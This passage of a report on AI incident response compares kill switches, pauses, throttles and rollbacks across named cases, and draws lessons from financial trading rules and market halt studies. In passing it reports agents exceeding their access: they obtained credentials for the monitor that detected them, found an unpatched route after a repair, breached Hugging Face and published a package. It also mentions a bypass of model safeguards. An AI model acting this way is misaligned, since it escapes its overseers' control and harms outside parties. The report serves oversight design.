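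Even if nobody can take a copy away, other companies can restrict what it can do. A payment provider can refuse its requests, and software makers can repair the flaws it can exploit. This was relevant to Fable 5 because one of the eight models that reproduced the demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot's family of open models. Repairing the vulnerability would protect the software's owner from both models.

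This lack of control can benefit customers. If the shop ran its refund agent on downloaded weights, it could keep every version and roll back at any time, and no developer could suspend the model. Competitors used the June suspension to make this argument. Lawfare describes a Japanese laboratory advertising a model "without the risk of export controls" and the US defense contractor Palantir urging customers to use open weights. If many customers follow that advice, future suspensions will affect fewer of the people they are meant to protect or restrain.

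## What the cases share, and how to judge proportionality and reversibility

Who can use an intervention and whether anybody has tested it can matter as much as its class. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 on the day the government's order arrived, but it had less control over the test machines that Irregular supplied.

### The cases side by side

| Case and class | Who could use it | What it acted on | Test beforehand | What it left running or unrepaired | How it ended |
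|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations (sandboxing) | Anthropic and Irregular | The test machines' network | No check of the connection | An open route to the internet | New tests require a check first |
| Agent frameworks (pause) | A clerk or other approver | One branch of a run | Khan's scripted tests | Parallel branches | The approver's answer |
| OpenAI's repair, July 5–7 (restriction) | OpenAI's responders | Agents' credentials and known routes | Three outside connection attempts, which failed | The models, and a service with internet access | OpenAI resumed evaluations on July 7 |
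| OpenAI's stop, July 19–20 (halt) | OpenAI's responders | The evaluation | None reported | Accounts and programs the agents had created | No restart reported |
| Cruise's collision stop (halt) | The car's software | One car | None reported for this kind of crash | The car's ability to move | The software moved the car again almost at once |
| Waymo's power-cut response (pause) | Waymo | Its cars in the area | None reported for an outage this large | Cars that still had to park | Waymo returned the cars to depots in waves |
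| PocketOS's recovery (state rollback) | PocketOS and Railway | The database | None reported | Newer customers' accounts at Stripe | Railway restored the newer data |
| GPT-4o (version rollback) | OpenAI | The version users reached | Use by the same customers days earlier | Advice the model had already given | OpenAI kept the update withdrawn |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (suspension) | The US government, through Anthropic | Access to two models | None reported | Eight models that could produce the same demonstration | Access returned in stages over 19 days |

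Companies don't publish every test they run, so the fourth column may understate their testing. Still, the GPT-4o rollback is the only one of these interventions that had a realistic trial beforehand, and it went fairly smoothly. OpenAI also tested its July repair, but only against a route the staff already knew about, and agents soon found another.

Every intervention left something behind, usually in a place its user couldn't see or didn't control. The clerk couldn't see the parallel branch, and PocketOS couldn't restore Stripe's records. Outsiders sometimes acted before the people in charge did. Hugging Face contained the breach on its own systems before OpenAI knew about it, and PyPI removed the package that Mythos 5 had published.

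No company reported using throttling in these incidents, which is slightly surprising because a quota is easy to impose and lift. One possible explanation is that a single action did much of the damage in several cases, and a rate limit would have let that action through. Knight Capital differs from the other cases because its intervention spread the fault from one server to eight.

### Four measures of an intervention

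**Coverage** is the share of an agent's side effects that a control governs. Suppose the online shop's agent issues 1,000 refunds a day through an approval gate and 50 store credits through a tool that bypasses the gate. The gate covers about 95 percent of side effects by number. If refunds average $40 and credits $200, it covers only 80 percent by value, which is more useful for the shop to know.

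To test coverage, engineers can set the gate to block everything, run a script that attempts every kind of side effect, and count what arrives in the logs of the payment service, the mail server and the database. They have to count there because their own list of tools will omit any they have forgotten. Complete mediation means 100 percent coverage, which a test can disprove but can't fully prove.

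**Stop latency** is the time from the order to stop until the last side effect. If an agent makes 2 tool calls a second, each with a side effect, a latency of 30 seconds allows 60 more side effects. A group of 1,200 such agents, about as many as took part in the message board before the Hugging Face breach, would cause 72,000.

A stand-down drill measures the latency. Staff should repeat it at different points in a run and report the slowest result as well as the average, because one blocking payment tool can keep running long after everything else has stopped. The drill doesn't count the time before anyone gives the order. In the five and a half hours between OpenAI's July 19 alert and its response, an agent making 2 calls a second would make about 40,000 calls.

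**Residue** is whatever remains after the stop and the repair. Suppose 40 of the 60 late calls only read records, 12 edit files, 6 send refunds and 2 send e-mails. If staff restore all the files and recover 5 refunds, the residue is one refund and two e-mails. Staff can measure residue in a drill by listing every difference between the outside services' records before the run and after the repair. They also have to check what the agent read and where it sent that information, because a leaked address doesn't appear as a changed record.

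**Restoration time** is the time from the stop until the service works again and its records are correct. A company can measure it by timing a full restore on a copy of the system, including any wait for approval. The GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours. PocketOS had a working system the next day but didn't get its missing data back until the third day, so a company should record service and data restoration times separately.

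Improving one measure can make another worse. Immediately revoking the refund agent's keys keeps stop latency short but may leave payments without records, which adds residue and lengthens restoration. A buyer should therefore be wary of a kill switch whose seller advertises only its speed.

### A simple model of the choice

Someone who receives an alarm rarely knows whether it is true. A simple model compares the options by their expected loss:

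Expected loss = p(1 − e)H + c

Here p is the chance that the alarm is true, e is the share of the harm the intervention prevents, H is the harm if nobody acts, and c is the loss caused by intervening. The organization incurs c even if the alarm is false. If it does nothing, e and c are both zero, so the expected loss is pH.

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 1,000. Throttling prevents 60 percent of the harm and costs 2, while halting prevents 95 percent and costs 50.

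| Chance that the alarm is true | Do nothing | Throttle | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.4 | 50.05 |
| 5% | 50 | 22 | 52.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 202 | 75 |

Throttling has an expected loss of 400p + 2, against 1,000p for doing nothing, so it is better when p is above 2/600, or about 0.3 percent. Halting has an expected loss of 50p + 50. It beats throttling when 350p is greater than 48, which means above about 14 percent. In general, a stronger measure becomes worthwhile when p exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra harm it prevents:

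p* = (c₂ − c₁) / ((e₂ − e₁)H)

Throttling is therefore the best choice for a wide range of doubtful alarms, but that range depends on the size of the harm. If H were 10,000, halting would be better above about 1.4 percent.

The four measures supply some of the inputs. Poor coverage and a long stop latency reduce e, and a long restoration time raises c. Good repair reduces H. If the shop could recover 700 of the 1,000, 300 would be at stake, and halting would be better than throttling only above about 46 percent.

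### What the model omits

**Irreversible harm.** The formula treats harm as an amount that can be repaid. Money can't undo the harm to a customer whose address has reached a stalker, and a loss that closes the shop is worse than a hundred losses of a hundredth the size. For such harms, it makes sense to intervene at a lower probability than the formula gives. For irreversible interventions, it makes sense to require a higher one. If a developer destroys a model's weights and the alarm proves false, it has lost every future use of the model, which is easy to underestimate when entered as a single figure.

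**Delay.** The figures hold only if each measure takes effect at once. If harm builds up evenly over an hour and a halt needs 30 minutes of approvals, the halt prevents only about 48 percent of it. An immediate throttle prevents more and disrupts less, so it's better no matter how likely the alarm is to be true.

The model also assumes that staff choose one measure and stick to it. They could instead throttle immediately, spend six minutes checking the alarm, and halt only if it is true. Without intervention, 100 of the 1,000 in harm would occur during the check, and the throttle lets through 40 of that. The halt then lets through 5 percent of the remaining 900, which is 45. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, the expected loss is 2 + p(40 + 45 + 50), or 2 + 135p. An immediate halt is better only if p is above about 56 percent, compared with 14 percent in the earlier comparison.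 The gain disappears if the check is slow or uninformative, or if most of the harm happens in the first minute.

A backup control should use different keys, machines and staff from the primary control where possible, so that the two are less likely to fail together. If a throttle and a halt each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, they fail together one time in a hundred. If both depend on the same server, they may fail together one time in ten. An agent can also disable the control and the alarm at once. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had detected them.

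**Who bears the losses.** The person deciding may bear c while someone else suffers H. Stopping ExploitGym on June 27 would have delayed OpenAI's research, but much of the harm from continuing fell on Hugging Face. If a developer in the illustrative example counted only a tenth of the harm, the formula would put the threshold for halting at 137 percent, so the developer would never choose a halt over a throttle, even if certain that the alarm was true. The opposite problem arises with a government order, because officials may get credit for preventing harm while customers suffer the interruption.

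### Two cases under the three tests

The model corresponds loosely to the three parts of a proportionality test. A measure is suitable if its e is above zero for the stated aim, necessary if no gentler alternative works as well, and balanced if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the losses it causes.

Restoring the earlier GPT-4o was a suitable way to stop new sycophantic answers. Whether it was necessary is less obvious, since OpenAI's change to the system prompt was quicker and gentler, but that change was less effective. The benefit of ending harmful flattery of hundreds of millions of people also outweighed the loss to users, who gave up a few days' improvements and went back to a model they knew.

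Whether suspending Fable 5 was suitable depends on the government's aim. It was a suitable way to give experts time to test the bypass, but a poor way to keep attackers from obtaining a demonstration that other models could reportedly produce.

The case for necessity is weaker, because Anthropic could have sent cybersecurity requests to an older model instead. But officials would have had to trust the program that identified those requests, and someone had just bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The case is weaker still for Mythos 5. Anthropic already knew who its partners were, so the government could probably have written its June 26 list of approved organizations on June 12.

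The June order was open-ended, but the balance changed during the suspension as uncertainty about the bypass shrank and customers' losses grew. An order should therefore have a review date, when officials have to justify it again using what they have learned.

### Automatic and human triggers

A computer can trigger a stop much faster than a person can, but it may do so too often. Suppose one agent run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, it flags 95 harmful runs and 999 harmless ones. Only about 9 percent of the flagged runs are harmful, even though the monitor sounds accurate. At these rates, a flag justifies an automatic throttle but not an automatic halt.

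False alarms also make people less likely to respond to true ones. If a stranger can trigger an automatic halt, for example by sending the agent suspicious text, they can use it to attack the shop. An automatic measure should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, unless the possible harm is extreme.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts is a compromise that makes stopping the default, so nobody has to prove that an incident is real. An agent making 2 calls a second could still make 3,600 calls in half an hour, so it would be sensible to add an automatic throttle during that time. An opinion article in Gulf News notes that the rule depends on detection and execution, and calls for independent tests of whether staff can identify a problem, contain it and restore the service safely.

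The right response also depends on the cause of the incident. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) reserves automatic circuit breakers for accidents, where breaking the connection that sustains the harmful process ends it. He wants people to authorize each escalation against an adversarial system, and to remove the threat before relaxing any containment.

Human authorization has a serious drawback in these cases because it takes time, which an adaptive system can use. Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures include shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, and no sensible designer would leave that decision to an automatic rule. He would reduce the difficulty by preparing society for such shutdowns with measures such as food reserves and spare power supplies. In the model, preparation lowers c, so officials can justify acting on weaker evidence.

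### What trading firms have to test

European Union law already requires trading firms to test how they stop their software. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue they use. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". To use it selectively, a firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

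*Kill functionality* (2017), by the EU's markets regulator ESMA, explains that a firm can combine switches and procedures, including gradual ones that avoid disrupting the market. It doesn't have to use one piece of software with a single button, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset of them. The online shop could adopt the same standard, so that one decision stopped every refund agent, or only those handling large refunds, without separate approvals.

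Firms can cancel only orders that haven't passed their commit point. Completed trades remain, so firms also need a plan for managing the positions they are left with. They must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and must review and test those arrangements every year.

As part of its annual self-assessment, the firm stress-tests its trading systems and controls, including the kill functionality. It runs twice the highest volume of messages and trades it has handled in the previous six months, without affecting live trading. If the shop's busiest day had 3,000 refunds, an equivalent test would use 6,000. Such a test might have revealed Waymo's problem with simultaneous requests for confirmation. The firm's risk managers write up the results, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any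 deficiencies.

Several other rules would be useful for agents:

- After a set number of repeated executions, the system disables itself until a designated employee turns it back on.
- Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds of the event.
- Regulators and trading venues must always be able to reach the staff who monitor trading, and the firm must periodically test these lines of communication.
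- The firm must compare its own records with those of the venues and brokers it deals with.

The automatic stop with a manual restart would have suited the Cruise car, which stopped and then moved again on its own. It would work less well for a fleet in a power cut, because every stopped car would need an employee at the same time. The rule on communication addresses outsiders' need to reach someone with the authority to stop an agent.

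The regulation has gaps as a model for testing. It requires cancellation to be immediate but sets no maximum time in seconds, and it doesn't require firms to publish how their controls performed. Firms also assess themselves. In 2022, more than four years after the regulation began to apply, Nordic stock markets suffered a flash crash, which led to a Europe-wide review of firms' controls on outgoing orders in 2024. ESMA (2026) then issued a briefing for national supervisors because they had been applying the rules differently.

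According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, ESMA expects supervisors to check how firms consider their use of AI in the annual assessment. ESMA also warns that a series of small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested. The GPT-4o update went wrong in a similar way, when changes that each looked beneficial caused problems in combination.

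Financial firms have another reason to test, because they often bear the losses themselves. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in its accident. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes the case as the first under a US rule that requires brokers to control erroneous and excessive orders, and reports a $12 million settlement. The penalty added less than 3 percent to the loss. An AI developer whose agent damages another company may not bear a comparable loss, so a legal duty to test would probably make more difference for the developer.

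### Whether market-wide and single-stock halts work

Exchanges also stop trading in a share, or in the whole market, when prices move too sharply. These halts have happened often enough for economists to measure their effects, which is not yet true of halts for AI systems. Their results conflict, largely because it's hard to know what prices would have done without the halt. Exchanges halt trading when prices are already unstable, so comparing halted shares with ordinary ones makes halts look harmful.

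*How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compares Nasdaq trading under pause rules introduced after May 2010 with trading during similar price movements before those rules. Pauses helped traders find an appropriate price during the break but increased volatility and made shares harder to trade afterward. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examines halts in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on EU venues between April and December 2016. It found lower volatility after a halt but a wider gap between buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive.

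Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found better results in Tokyo. The exchange there sets its limits in yen, not percentages. A limit of 30 yen is 3 percent of a 1,000-yen price but only 2 percent of a 1,500-yen price, so some shares reach a pause more easily for reasons that have little to do with their risk. Comparing these shares with others separates the effect of the pause from the effect of the turmoil that caused it. The study covers pauses at the morning opening, with a median length of three minutes, in shares of the 500 most valuable companies from 2014 to 2021.

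These pauses reduced volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders could still submit orders during a pause, and some offered trades in the opposite direction. The benefit was smaller for highly volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling. This method is probably more convincing than comparing different periods, since much else about a market can change between them. But it measures the effect of one more pause on an exchange that already has them, while Hautsch and Horvath also capture how the existence of pauses changes what traders do.

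Traders may rush to sell before a halt locks them in, which brings the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect" and finds trading patterns consistent with it. Volatility and trading activity both rose as the market approached the threshold. China may have experienced an extreme version in January 2016. Its new market-wide breaker, set at a 5 percent fall, went off on two of its first four days, and regulators soon abolished it. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen recommends setting wider thresholds in markets that are normally volatile and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone.

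The WFE, the exchanges' trade body, disputes the magnet effect. It studied the four US market-wide halts of March 2020 and reports that traders held back just before them and that share prices stabilized afterward. The WFE represents the businesses that run these halts, so its conclusion needs independent support. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* provides some support, finding that although volatility rose immediately after trading reopened, so did trading volume, particularly purchases of the hardest-hit shares. But all four halts came within ten days, during the same pandemic shock, which is too little evidence to settle the question.

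The evidence supports only cautious conclusions about AI. The Tokyo pauses worked because people acted during them, and OpenAI's brief stop in early July didn't prevent the breach because staff didn't find the remaining route. A threshold set too close to normal activity will stop a lot of harmless activity, whether share trades or refunds. But market halts are largely meant to let people reconsider, and a faulty agent won't reconsider while it waits. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when the main exchange halted a share, trading on other exchanges largely stopped as investors waited for the main exchange's price, but helper agents may carry on when their parent stops.

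Exchanges rehearse these halts together. Under a New York Stock Exchange rule described in an SEC release, the exchange must take part in every industry-wide test. Members in a test must report any failure to process the test messages, and the exchanges must analyze every real halt for the SEC. After March 2020, the SEC also requested a joint study, which became the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). AI developers and the companies that rely on their models have no equivalent rehearsal, although the suspension of Fable 5 affected many kinds of customers on the same evening.

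### Testing duties for AI

The clearest duty to test a stop function every year comes from financial law, and it already applies to AI systems that trade. Linklaters notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't class AI-based trading as high-risk, so the act's requirement for a stop button wouldn't cover it.

Once it applies, Article 9 requires providers of systems the act classes as high-risk to test that those systems meet the act's requirements before they go on the market. These requirements include the ability to stop safely under Article 14. Article 9 has no counterpart to the yearly stress test at double volume, even though a stop that worked at launch may fail after the operator connects a new tool.

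The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security verify compliance after an emergency order. That check comes when the company already needs the shutdown to work, whereas an annual test can find a fault earlier. The Secretary could still add regular tests to the rule on required capabilities. California may go further, since Gulf News reports that its governor also asked experts about independent checks of emergency shutoffs.

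Many organizations don't test unless they are required to. In Kiteworks' survey, 79 percent had no tested way to stop an agent, more than the 60 percent the company had forecast. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a mandatory kill switch would let customers verify controls instead of trusting vendors' claims. To do so, customers would have to run the tests themselves or see the results. A useful test report would give the four measures, the test conditions and any failures.

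A small shop can't reasonably maintain the kind of risk department a trading firm has. The European regulation accounts for such differences by adjusting many of its requirements to the nature, scale and complexity of a firm's business. For the refund agent, a drill on dummy accounts every year and after each new tool might be enough. A developer whose model runs agents at thousands of shops should test much more often, at volumes well above those of its busiest day, and have someone outside the company check the results.
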